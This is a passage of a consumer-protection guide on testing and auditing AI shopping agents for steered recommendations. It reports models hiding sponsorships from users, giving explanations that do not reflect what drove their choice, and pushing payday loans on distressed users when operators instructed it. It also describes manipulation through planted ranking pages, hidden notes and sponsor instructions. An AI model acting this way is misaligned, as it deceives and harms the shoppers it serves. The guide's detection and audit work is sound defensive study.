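That protection weakens if shoppers don't notice the bias. If only a share $q$ do, the condition becomes roughly $c < qL$. If $c$ is the extra $1.79 from the Shopify example and $q$ is the 22.3% who noticed bias in the Princeton trial, a dissatisfied shopper would have to cost the operator more than about $8 for honesty to be more profitable. The two figures come from quite different settings, so the $8 only illustrates the size of the problem.

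A related weakness of the free-access argument is that the people who need a free assistant may also be the ones bad sponsored advice hurts most. The payday loan results show this risk most clearly.

The evidence on labels gives shoppers less reason to fear a seller who buys a visible placement than one who can influence what the assistant writes. In the Princeton trial, the chatbot itself promoted the labelled books, and the labels did little to offset its arguments. Salvi and colleagues didn't test a labelled ad in its own box below an independent answer, which is what the audit found in ChatGPT. The closest condition put sponsored books first with neutral descriptions, which barely changed what people chose.

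Ads may become harder to separate from the rest of a chatbot's answer. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes research by Duke professor Ali Makhdoumi and a co-author at Google Research on when a chatbot should introduce an ad and how to embed it without interrupting the conversation.

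## Test a single recommendation

A shopper can test a recommendation by making small changes to her request and seeing whether the recommendation changes too. She has to test it indirectly because she can't see the product feed, the operator's instructions or most of the pages behind it. The eight steps below take about 45 minutes in total.

A shopper's suspicion that she is being steered is a poor substitute for testing. In two groups of the Princeton book trial, sponsored books received only better placement on the page, which sellers commonly buy. Salvi and colleagues report that the few participants in those groups who suspected bias did little better than chance at naming the promoted books. Of the books they named, only 24.4% were sponsored in the search group and 37.6% in the chatbot group. The trial didn't include planted reviews or false listings, which are probably even harder for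 a shopper to notice.

| Step | Time | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down needs and limits | 5 min | Indirect evidence: specific requests weaken some biases |
| 2. Ask again with memory off | 1 min | Mostly reasoning |
| 3. Ask for a comparison table with sources | 5 min | A direct test on sponsored flights; asking for sources rests on reasoning |
| 4. Reword the request and reorder the candidates | 5 min | Good evidence that both can change the answer |
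| 5. Run a swap test | 10 min | Experiments that used the same method |
| 6. Ask another company's agent | 5 min | Good evidence that agents differ |
| 7. Open the deciding sources and check the seller's address | 10 min | Known planted pages and fake shops; the check itself rests on reasoning |
| 8. Look for missing candidates | 5 min | Mostly reasoning |

The times are rough guesses. Apart from step 3, no step has direct evidence that it protects ordinary shoppers.

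### Step 1: Write down needs and limits

The commuter whose agent recommended headphones F should list her requirements and preferences before she asks again. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) separates a user's firm requirements from her preferences, and both from assumptions the model adds. The commuter's headphones must be wireless, cost no more than $150 and stay comfortable over glasses for an hour. She prefers strong noise cancelling, then low weight. Any battery that lasts a day's travel will do.

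With this list she can see which of her needs the agent never asked about, a gap an operator could exploit, as in Li's simulation. She can also check her firm requirements one by one. Recommendations seldom violate simple ones. Hallak and colleagues checked 924 headphone recommendations against what users had said about the connection and confirmed no violations, though they couldn't settle 129 cases. Comfort over glasses is harder to verify because specification sheets don't usually cover it, which gives sellers more room to make claims about it.

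A specific request also slightly weakens the preference for famous brands. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) put 80 shopping questions to three AI search services, with and without a short description of the buyer and her attitude to price. A brand that people googled ten times as often as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred when there was no description, and in 0.80 to 0.89 more when there was one, depending on the description.

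### Step 2: Ask again with memory off

She then repeats the request in a new conversation with memory switched off, to see whether a saved note caused the first answer. The agent recommends F again, so a note is unlikely to be the reason.

Switching memory off also hides clues about her income. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6%. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated their study and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it in 10% to 15% of trials to users with $500 and in 88% to 93% to users with $200,000. The sponsored flight is no better than the cheaper one, though a richer user can more easily afford it.

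Logging out removes even more personal information, but may switch you to a weaker model. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used Gemini without an account, the default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the November 2026 test, only that model ever bought the product with the hidden note.

### Step 3: Ask for a comparison table with sources

The commuter now asks the agent to put all the candidates in a neutral table showing price, weight, noise cancelling, comfort over glasses and seller, with a source for each entry. She asks it to finish the table before recommending the pair that best fits her list.

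*Just Ask for a Table* tested a similar request on its twelve models (ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), using the same kind of flight booking as the original study. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other flight, which had a comparable schedule, cost $500 to $700. The researchers added one of four requests, each no longer than thirty tokens, to the user's message and ran each version 100 times per model.

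| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table first, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

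Asking for a table cut the rate to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was a small IBM model, at 8%. Asking for an independent adviser was much less reliable, and with one Google model it had no effect.

The user's table request worked better than the operator's standing instructions to put the customer first. Those instructions cut GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the table request cut it to zero. These rates depend partly on which model judges the answers. When the open models received no added request, three judges put their rate at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same answers. However, all three found that the table request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

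The title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. The same rule without a table worked almost as well, and the researchers didn't test a table without the rule. Much of the benefit may come from stating a clear criterion, which is a good reason not to skip step 1. The table might help less when the sponsored product is cheap, or when the products differ in ways harder to compare than price. The test also used accurate flight data, but a table built from a false listing will repeat the false figure.

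Loans were the harmful exception. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 answers to a user in financial distress, almost as consistently as the two OpenAI models. The researchers didn't try the table request with loans. They argue that a user in financial distress can't shop around, so only the model's safety training could protect them.

The advice to ask for sources is based on reasoning, but without that request, much of an answer may be unsourced. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, Gemini attached sources to a median of 39% of each answer's text.

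Suppose the commuter's table shows that C is cheaper and lighter and has stronger noise cancelling. Under comfort over glasses, C's entry is "not stated", while F's is "best for glasses wearers", with a citation to a ranking site she has never heard of. The agent recommends F again, so its choice probably depends on that one entry. A switch to C wouldn't have proved steering, because asking for structured output can itself change a recommendation, as Hallak and colleagues point out.

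### Step 4: Reword the request and reorder the candidates

Next she rewords her request, for instance to "I wear spectacles, and the ear pads mustn't press on the frame". The agent may have recommended F because its listing matched the wording of her first request. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that retrieval, such as web search, makes answers more accurate but doesn't guarantee the same answer to a reworded question.

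She can't control the order of the agent's search results, but she can paste the seven candidates into a new conversation, then do the same in reverse order. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) attributes the effect of order to the fact that language models process text in one direction, so when a model reaches the first listing, it has no others to compare it with. In a test by Hallak and colleagues, the small model Llama-8B compared its own car recommendation with another car, in both orders. In 25.6% of trials, it chose the first-listed car both times.

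An agent's answer may change even when nobody has steered it. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from two countries. When the same service answered the same question twice, the first item differed 32% of the time. Even ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites were not identical. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai got a similar result when 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*.

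So if the commuter gets C after reversing the list, she should repeat both versions a few times before concluding that the order changed the recommendation. Detecting a small effect takes far more runs than a shopper will want to make.

An unchanged answer, with F winning in both wordings and both orders, is also weak evidence, because whatever made F attractive the first time will often do so again. In Hallak and colleagues' test, five larger models picked the car they had first recommended in both orders in 78.5% to 85.8% of trials, although they weren't told which one it was.

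### Step 5: Run a swap test

She copies the table into a new conversation, tells the agent to use nothing else, and changes one thing at a time. She first runs the table unchanged, and F still wins. The table leaves out hidden text, photographs and the seller's phrasing, so if F had lost, one of those might have helped it earlier.

**Hiding the brands.** She replaces every brand name with a letter. Names matter most when the products are otherwise equal. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models on ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had a rating 0.1 stars higher, it beat the real one 64% of the time.

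The commuter has to hide all the names at once. If she renamed only F, it might lose simply because the new name was unfamiliar. When Monaco and colleagues put an invented name on one of five product pages and left the others unchanged, that page's average rank worsened from 3.21 to 3.65.

Replacing names with letters doesn't completely hide a brand either. When Monaco and colleagues removed the brand, product and technology names, codes and web address from pages, models still guessed the brand correctly 38% of the time. If F loses once its name is gone, that shows only that the brand mattered, since models have brand preferences even without interference from sellers. In the commuter's test, F still wins without its name.

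**Removing the deciding claim.** She then deletes "best for glasses wearers", and the agent picks C. In Chu and Hou's experiments, an unknown brand beat the familiar one in 73% of trials when its description included invented clinical evidence, and in about 4% without it. At those rates, if she ran the agent once with such a claim and once without, the brand would win only with the claim about 70% of the time ($0.73 \times 0.96$).

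A weaker claim is much harder to catch this way. If it raises F's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, F wins only with the claim in 36% of paired runs and only without it in 16%. In the other 48%, F wins both runs or neither.

The commuter can also add the same claim to every row. When all nine invented brands in Chu and Hou's test used the persuasive language, the models went back to the real brand 93.8% of the time. If her agent picks C once both rows mention glasses, F probably won because C's seller hadn't mentioned them, though she still doesn't know which pair is more comfortable.

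### Why the agent's reasons don't settle it

If you ask the agent why it chose F, the reasons it gives often don't match what moved the ranking. The model writes new text based on the conversation, which already includes its recommendation and any misleading material, rather than looking up a record of how it made the choice.

A model's explanation can also leave out something that appears in its reasoning. In *Just Ask for a Table*, an early version of the scoring wrongly counted the words "Sponsoring Partners" in the reasoning as disclosure, although the reasoning isn't part of the answer to the user. Under the corrected scoring, the open models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 72% of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight.

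The question is still worth asking because the answer may name a claim to remove in the swap test. In this example, the answer would probably mention glasses.

### Step 6: Ask another company's agent

The commuter gives her list to an agent from another company, without mentioning F. That agent has different standing instructions, a different model and none of her saved notes, so it is a useful check on the first operator. Suppose it also recommends F.

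How much a second agent's opinion adds depends on whether the two agents can be misled independently. If each has a one-in-five chance of being misled into picking F, and the causes are unrelated, both will be misled one time in 25. If the same planted page misleads both, they will both pick F one time in five, which is as often as one agent would alone, so the second opinion adds nothing.

ChatGPT and Gemini usually cite different websites, so their agreement is somewhat more informative. But an agent may read many pages that it doesn't cite. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, searches through OpenAI's developer interface returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answers cited about three. So two agents can share a source that neither cites. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compared AI search services on 1,000 ranking questions, found that they rely on a concentrated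 set of shared sources for niche subjects, which makes agreement on a little-known brand especially weak evidence.

AI shopping agents commonly disagree, often without any manipulation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that for 14 of their 200 questions, one service almost always ranked an item first that another never listed. The commuter should therefore pay more attention to the second agent's evidence than to which product it picks. Here it cites the same unfamiliar ranking site as the first, so she effectively still has one source.

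### Step 7: Open the deciding sources and check the seller's address

She only needs to read the links behind the deciding claim. Collecting the links from all her earlier runs helps, because repeated requests turn up new ones. In the same audit, ChatGPT showed an average of 2.65 websites per question after one request and 5.56 after three.

The ranking site is two months old. It gives no measurements, repeats sentences from F's listing and has the same contact address as F's maker. This is good evidence that the page was planted, and together with the swap test it suggests that the page changed the recommendation. It doesn't prove that F is uncomfortable, so she looks for a reviewer who wore both pairs with glasses and finds one who preferred C.

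Before she buys C, she checks the shop's web address against the maker's official site. This takes a minute or two and is worth doing even when every other test has gone well.

### Step 8: Look for missing candidates

All the tests so far compare only products that the agent found. The agent may have missed a better pair because it searched only one shop or because a retailer blocked it, as Amazon did with Muse.

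The model's knowledge can also narrow the search. Monaco and colleagues examined the first search GPT-5.5 made, before it had any web results. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned were in that first search, compared with 7% of the least popular. The gap was much smaller in insurance and not clear in the other two sectors.

The easiest way to check a recommendation is to run an ordinary web search and look at which product models an independent test included. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that only 18% of the sources returned by either Google's AI Overviews or its ordinary results appeared in both, and the overlap was even lower for shopping questions. An ordinary search will therefore often turn up pages that the agent's answer didn't show.

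Suppose the commuter finds an eighth pair, H, which costs $139 and did well in two independent tests. She should add it to the table and ask the agent why it was missing. It may be out of stock, or too tight over glasses. If there is no such reason, she should add H to the shortlist with C. Its absence alone isn't evidence that somebody removed it.

### A steered result that passes every test

F's maker could instead send reviewers headphones selected for better noise cancelling than the ones it sells. The reviewers would test them honestly and publish excellent results.

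F now wins with memory on or off, in any order and under any name. The table cites real, independent measurements. Removing the noise-cancelling figure makes F lose, but that looks like a sensible response to relevant information. Another company's agent also picks F from the same reviews. The sources are genuine, the shop is the official one, and no obvious candidate is missing.

The commuter will discover the problem only when she uses the headphones on the train, or when ordinary buyers begin to complain. Her best remaining protection is the right to return them.

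### What each test can reveal

| Test | Listing | Wider web | Memory | Training data | Operator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written needs | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | False facts about the needs on the list |
| Memory off | No | No | Yes | No | No | Purchase history that the operator still uses |
| Table with sources | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | False entries with a convincing source |
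| New wording and order | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Anything that works in every wording and order |
| Swap test | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Weak effects; two causes that would each be enough alone |
| Another company's agent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Pages, false facts and brand preferences that both agents share |
| Sources and address | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Pages the agent read but didn't cite; dishonest test samples |
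| Missing candidates | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Good products that nobody has reviewed |

"Yes" means the test can expose influence through that entry point fairly directly, but may not always do so. Training data has no "Yes" because none of these tests can tell a planted brand preference from one that arose in ordinary training.

### How much testing a purchase deserves

Testing is worth the time if

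$$p \times L > w \times t$$

where $p$ is the chance that it prevents a bad purchase, $L$ is what that purchase would cost the shopper, $t$ is the time it takes and $w$ is what an hour is worth to her. If the commuter values her time at $20 an hour, the full procedure costs her about $15. If it prevents a bad purchase one time in five, the mistake has to cost at least $75 to justify it. That is about half the price of the headphones, and she may be able to return them.

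For most purchases of this size, the first three steps and a look at the seller's address are enough, and they take about 13 minutes. She should also do the swap test if the table shows that the recommendation depends on one unfamiliar source or one vague claim. For a candle or a phone cable, two minutes spent checking the price, the rating at another shop and the seller's address is enough.

For a washing machine, a laptop or a holiday she can't cancel, she should go through all eight steps and repeat the most important comparisons. She should finish before she approves a payment, because an agent that can buy leaves little time between recommending a product and ordering it.

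Price is a poor guide to how much checking a purchase needs when a bad product could injure someone or put them in debt. A cheap food supplement or a second-hand child seat needs a safety check from a source other than the agent, such as a pharmacist or the official recall list. Someone in financial trouble shouldn't use these steps to choose a payday loan, because even the best one they find would be a bad loan.

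## Measure a small bias across many runs

The commuter's swap test can expose a claim that determines her recommendation, but it would almost always miss one that raises F's chance of being recommended from 10% to 15%. That increase would give the seller 50,000 more recommendations per million requests. A consumer group, journalist or researcher can detect the increase by running the same comparison hundreds of times.

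### How much answers vary without tampering

The auditor first needs to know how much an agent's answers normally vary between runs. Search Engine Journal reports that in Fishkin and O'Donnell's SparkToro study, volunteers ran each prompt 60 to 100 times per platform, and ChatGPT or Google had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* adds that the study has not been peer reviewed and that neither author is a data scientist.

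An agent's lists of brands can keep changing even when nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose ten headphone brands each have a 50% chance of appearing in an answer, independently of one another. Two answers will name the same brands with a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. The auditor should therefore measure how often one particular product wins, because that rate can be quite stable while the lists vary.

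Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated questions to AI services and measured how much the products named in the answers overlapped. Of all the products named in two ChatGPT answers, an average of 17.8% appeared in both. The figure was 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for Google's AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Two ChatGPT answers were about as different from each other as a ChatGPT answer was from an AI Overview, so a journalist who asks each service once and gets different products has learned almost nothing about how the services differ.

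Models vary much less when they choose from a fixed list. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (2026) saved 20 products for each of six searches and gave each list to three Claude models 50 times. On average, Sonnet 5 made its most common choice in 94% of runs, Opus 5 in 89% and Haiku 4.5 in 67%. Picking one product is easier to repeat than writing a list, but the gap with live assistants suggests that much of their variation comes from their search and other parts of the app.

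### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a consumer group suspects that the line "The commuter's favourite" in F's description influences a shopping agent. It could test this in seven steps:

1. **Write down the hypothesis.** Here it is that the line changes how often the agent puts F first when someone asks for headphones under $150 to wear with glasses. The group should also decide in advance what counts as a win, because anyone who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find one that moved.
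2. **Build matched versions.** The two lists of headphones should be identical except for that line. Any added sentence can help a product, so the other version of F's description should have a neutral sentence of similar length. F also needs room to move up or down. Monaco and colleagues had models rank five unaltered pages first, then altered the one with an average rank closest to third.
3. **Randomise the order.** The group shuffles the seven headphones and uses each shuffled order once with the line and once without it. Otherwise, a position effect could look like an effect of the line.
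4. **Record the model and the date.** The same model name can refer to different versions over time. The group should save the name it requested, the name the provider reports, the settings and the full answers. The logged-out ChatGPT website doesn't show which model answered.
5. **Fix the number of runs and mix the versions.** Each run needs a new conversation, and the two versions should alternate in random order. If the group tests one version on Monday and the other on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could cause the difference. It also shouldn't stop as soon as the result looks significant, since repeated checking gives chance more opportunities to produce a gap.
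6. **Compare the results.** The group should publish the size of the difference and its uncertainty, even if it finds nothing.
7. **Repeat after every model update.** A bias can disappear or reverse, as it did when Google updated Gemini during the ACES study.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used a similar design to test whether saved notes about a user change which news sources an agent cites. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, always with the same ten search results for each question. Hagar matched each run with a note to a run without one that used the same model, question and order of results. The study included 3,000 runs.

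A note that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. Hagar also tested a placebo, a note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. The placebo had no detectable effect, so the content of the other notes mattered, not just their presence.

To check whether chance could explain the differences, Hagar randomly swapped the labels "note" and "no note" within the matched pairs 100,000 times. If the swapped data rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. A consumer group could use the same method for headphones.

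### What ten or forty runs can detect

Suppose the group runs each version ten times, and F wins nine times with the line and three times without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called $p$, of a gap at least this large if the line had no effect. F won 12 of the 20 runs, so the test counts the ways in which chance could divide those 12 wins between the versions:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{3}+\binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{2}}{\binom{20}{12}} = 2 \times \frac{1{,}245}{125{,}970} \approx 0.02$$

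Each bracket gives the number of ways to choose the lower number of runs from the upper number. The top of the fraction counts results of 9 against 3 and 10 against 2, and the 2 in front doubles the total to include equally large gaps in the other direction. Researchers usually call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05. If the line had no effect, a test with that limit would give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But a $p$ of 0.02 doesn't mean there is a 2% chance that the line has no effect.

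If one version wins nine of its ten runs and the other wins four, $p$ is about 0.06 and the result is no longer significant. One extra win changes whether the result is significant, although the evidence is nearly the same. Ten runs per version are enough to detect only very large effects.

With more runs, the group can use a simpler approximation. Suppose F wins 14 of 40 runs with the line and 6 of 40 without it, or 35% against 15%. The $z$ score divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance alone would typically produce:

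$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.35-0.15}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75/40}} \approx 2.07$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are F's shares of wins in the two versions, $\bar p$ is their average and $n$ is the number of runs per version. A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so this result is barely significant. Fisher's test is more conservative and gives a $p$ of about 0.07, so the group should choose its test before it sees the data.

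The result also fails if F was one of ten products the group tested. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% limit by ten, which raises the required $z$ to about 2.81. Hagar used Holm's correction, a refinement that applies the strictest limit to the strongest result and gradually relaxes it for the others.

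### How many runs a small effect needs

Before it starts, the group should choose the smallest effect it wants to detect and calculate the number of runs this requires. A common target is 80% power, which means that if the effect is real and of that size, four out of five such audits will find it. The number of runs per version is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

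The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last column of the table uses the stricter limit for ten products.

| F wins without the line | F wins with the line | Runs per version, one product | Runs per version, each of ten products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 97 | 165 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 338 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 | 1,164 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 | 2,655 |
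| 10% | 12% | 3,841 | 6,516 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A shopper who runs each version ten times can't detect a rise from 10% to 15%, since she would expect one win without the line and one or two with it.

An auditor can, however. Comparing 10% with 15% takes 1,372 runs in total, which would cost about $15 at 1.1 cents each. An agent that searches the web or reasons at length can cost far more. Doing the same runs by hand in a consumer app, at two minutes each, would take about 46 hours.

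Even then, the result won't be very precise. If F wins 10% of 686 runs without the line and 15% of 686 with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The group could report that the line probably helps F, but not whether it helps a little or a lot.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that an agent is unbiased, especially in a small test. One of Hagar's notes described a user who distrusts mainstream media. With this note, Claude Fable 5.1 cited an article containing misinformation in 20% of answers, up from 6% without it. With only 50 runs per version, that increase was far from significant after correction. Claude Opus 5.5's increase, from 24% to 54%, was significant.

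### More runs can't replace more products

A thousand runs with one pair of headphones measure the effect on that pair very precisely, but provide little evidence about other products. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials to estimate how much sellers' added sentences were worth in price, but they used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. With GPT-4o, the best-seller line was worth about 13% overall, but this ranged from 10% to over 26% across individual pairs of headphones.

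Search Engine Journal's test shows the same problem. The author reversed the product lists for eight skincare searches and ran each version ten times per model. Haiku picked the catalogue's top product in 28 of 80 runs when it came first and 11 of 80 when it came last. The formula gives a $z$ of about 3.1, but this overstates the evidence because the 80 runs came from only eight searches. Haiku almost stopped picking the product in just two of them.

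To make a claim about listings in general, the group would do better to test 20 products with 35 runs each than one product with 700. When it calculates the uncertainty, it should treat all the runs for one product as a single unit. Monaco and colleagues did this with shopping questions. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole questions, each with all its answers, and measured how much the result changed. The wording of the request also matters. In Buecheler and colleagues' tests, the effect of the strongest cues varied by up to about 8 percentage points across four versions of the same request.

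Different behaviors can also produce the same share of wins. A 50% share may mean that the agent has no preference between two products, or that it picks whichever is listed first, as the small model Llama-3.1-8B did about 97% of the time.

The share of wins can also rank two lines in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked headphones described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over a pair described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the scarcity line. But the "keep it" wording offset a price increase of 22.3%, while the scarcity line offset only 1.6%. If the group cares about how much more shoppers might pay, it should also vary the price.

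### Testing a bare model or the real app

Most of these experiments give a bare model a fixed list through a developer interface. This is cheap and lets the auditor control everything, but the shopper's app adds its own instructions, search, memory and filters.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to the consumer app and the developer interface within a third of a second of each other. The app and the interface displayed no website in common in 60.9% of comparisons for ChatGPT and 43.4% for Gemini. ChatGPT's developer interface showed manufacturers' sites more often, while the app more often showed technology publishers such as TechRadar. An audit through the developer interface could therefore overstate how much sellers' own pages influence shoppers. The cause of the gap is unclear because the app and the interface may also have used different models.

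A sensible approach is to use the bare model to find which elements have an effect, then check the largest effects in the app. The method used by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues is a good template for the app tests. They started each request in a fresh browser without logging in, kept the location fixed, and asked all the questions once in random order before repeating any.

Auditing a live app is harder because the auditor controls the request but not the listings. A willing seller could solve this by adding and removing a line in its listing on randomly chosen days. The changes would have to be far enough apart for the agent to pick up each one.

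Published audits of live assistants have mostly measured how answers and sources vary, not whether anyone steered them. The audits by Fishkin and O'Donnell, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues all cover general assistants and search services, not retailers' own assistants such as Alexa for Shopping or Sparky, where the same company may run the agent and sell the products.

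### When no product is objectively best

The group compares the agent's choices with and without the line, so it can measure the line's effect without knowing which headphones are best. Allouah and colleagues designed ACES this way because most shopping choices have no correct answer.

A choice between listings that differ only in price does have a correct answer, but real products rarely differ in only one way.

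An auditor needs evidence from outside the agent to judge whether its advice is good. CHOICE, an Australian consumer group with its own accredited laboratory, reports in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that chatbots recommended poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous items. Laboratory results are a strong reference for safety and performance, but a weaker one for qualities such as how comfortable a product is to wear over glasses. They also can't show why the chatbot made a bad recommendation.

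Popularity with other buyers is easier to measure but a poor substitute. Hallak and colleagues warn that it can favour well-known products that don't fit a buyer's budget or needs. An auditor who used popularity as the reference would count a preference for famous brands as good advice.

### Separating the seller, the operator and the model

Once the group has measured a preference for F, it can look for the source by changing one part of the system at a time.

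| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of F's listing | Facts, brand, other listings, model | The seller's text |
| The brand name on F's listing | All the other text, model | A brand preference in the model |
| The model | Product list and instructions | A habit of one model |
| The standing instructions | Product list and model | The operator |
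| The shop's default ranking | Products and model | The shop |

Monaco and colleagues carried out the first two comparisons. The invented brand name affected the page's rank, but rewriting the page without changing the facts made almost no difference. The rewriting test didn't cover sellers who add false or persuasive claims. The models also favoured popular brands when they answered without web search, so the bias can't have come only from the pages they found.

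Changing the model can reveal a bias that no seller or operator caused. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of runs with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. In none of Search Engine Journal's six searches did all three Claude models choose the same product most often. Opus 5 described its pick as "safe" or "safest" in 222 of 300 runs. If only one model prefers F when other models are given the same list, a bias in that model is a likely explanation, although F's seller may have written the listing for that model.

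An operator's preference is the hardest to isolate from outside. If the app favours F but the same model doesn't when given the same candidates directly, something in the app causes the difference. It could be a sponsor's instruction or a harmless filter, and the group would need the operator's records to find out which. This may become easier in the European Union, which designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the designation brings obligations on independent audits and researchers' access to data.

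The shop can also cause a preference. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that use websites whose operators have their own interests, distinguishes paid placement from a default ranking that favours the platform's own products or partners. The agents in its simulated shop could sort the results differently. An auditor can instruct an agent to re-sort the results on a real site and see whether F still wins.

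The agent's own explanation can't replace these comparisons. In an experiment by Davidson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed a planted claim as fabricated, but the product with the claim still placed second. The product placed fifth in the run without the claim.

### Public profiles of agents' biases

Auditors would have less work if somebody regularly published these measurements. Buecheler and colleagues propose a profile of each model, listing how large a price increase each type of sales line can offset. They have released their test materials, code and results so others can add models.

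They argue against ranking models by a single score, because a high score can mean either that sales lines strongly affect a model's choices or that price barely does. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time and the small model Nova Micro 44% of the time. Sales lines seem to be worth a lot to Nova Micro mainly because price has so little effect on its choices.

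A profile also has to state how the auditor presented the products. For Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, the best-seller line offset a 2.0% price increase when the products were listed as plain text and a 10.8% increase when they were listed as structured data. Shopping agents often receive structured data, so a profile based on plain text could badly understate such a bias.

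Sellers can use these profiles too. Buecheler and colleagues used their measurements to pick the strongest of nine lines. When they tested it again, it offset a price increase 13.3 percentage points larger than the average line did. They therefore published their data but no ready-made collection of optimised descriptions. Keeping the profiles secret would probably do very little to protect shoppers, since a seller can run the same tests for a few dollars.

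## Act on a finding

In the headphone example, the commuter found that a two-month-old ranking site had the same contact address as F's maker. If her agent has already bought F, she can usually return the headphones without proving that the site steered the agent. If she also wants to complain, a complaint about a false statement is easier to support than one about why the agent chose F. Evidence of steering is more useful to the marketplace, the developer or a regulator, who can protect future shoppers.

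### What the shopper can do

She should save the evidence before contacting the seller, who can change a listing within minutes. A screenshot of the final recommendation isn't enough. She needs the whole conversation, dated copies of the listing and the pages the agent cited, any suspicious saved note, and the order confirmation. According to Legal 500, disputes over agents' purchases are likely to involve questions such as which products the agent considered, how it described the competing goods, whether it substituted another brand for the one she asked for, and what she saw before and after the purchase.

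In the EU and the UK, she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The United States has no such general right, so an American shopper depends on the shop's returns policy unless the headphones are faulty or don't match their description. If the seller refuses a refund it owes, she can ask her card company to dispute the payment.

She should also report the problem to whoever can remove its cause, which is the marketplace for a listing and the operator for a planted note or an undisclosed sponsor. She can report a web page through Google's search quality user report form, although Google says it uses these reports to improve its spam detection and doesn't promise to act on each one. A consumer authority may not act on a single complaint either, but many complaints about one seller can start an investigation. The most useful report quotes the false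 sentence next to the true figure, such as a claim of forty hours of battery life for headphones that last eighteen.

### What marketplaces and developers can do

A marketplace can remove a manipulative listing, which protects every shopper at once. Removal also hurts honest sellers whose listings a detector flags by mistake, and even a good detector would flag thousands of such listings in a large shop. Moving a flagged listing down the results while a person reviews it does less damage, but a small seller whose listing spends a week at the bottom in December could still lose a large part of the year's sales.

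The marketplace could instead rewrite every description in the same plain format. That would remove sales talk and any advantage from copying the shopper's wording, but it wouldn't correct a false claim about battery life, and it might remove true but unusual details. If the format has no field for comfort over glasses, the commuter's agent won't see the fact she cares about most, and a seller who designed headphones for people like her can't mention it in the description.

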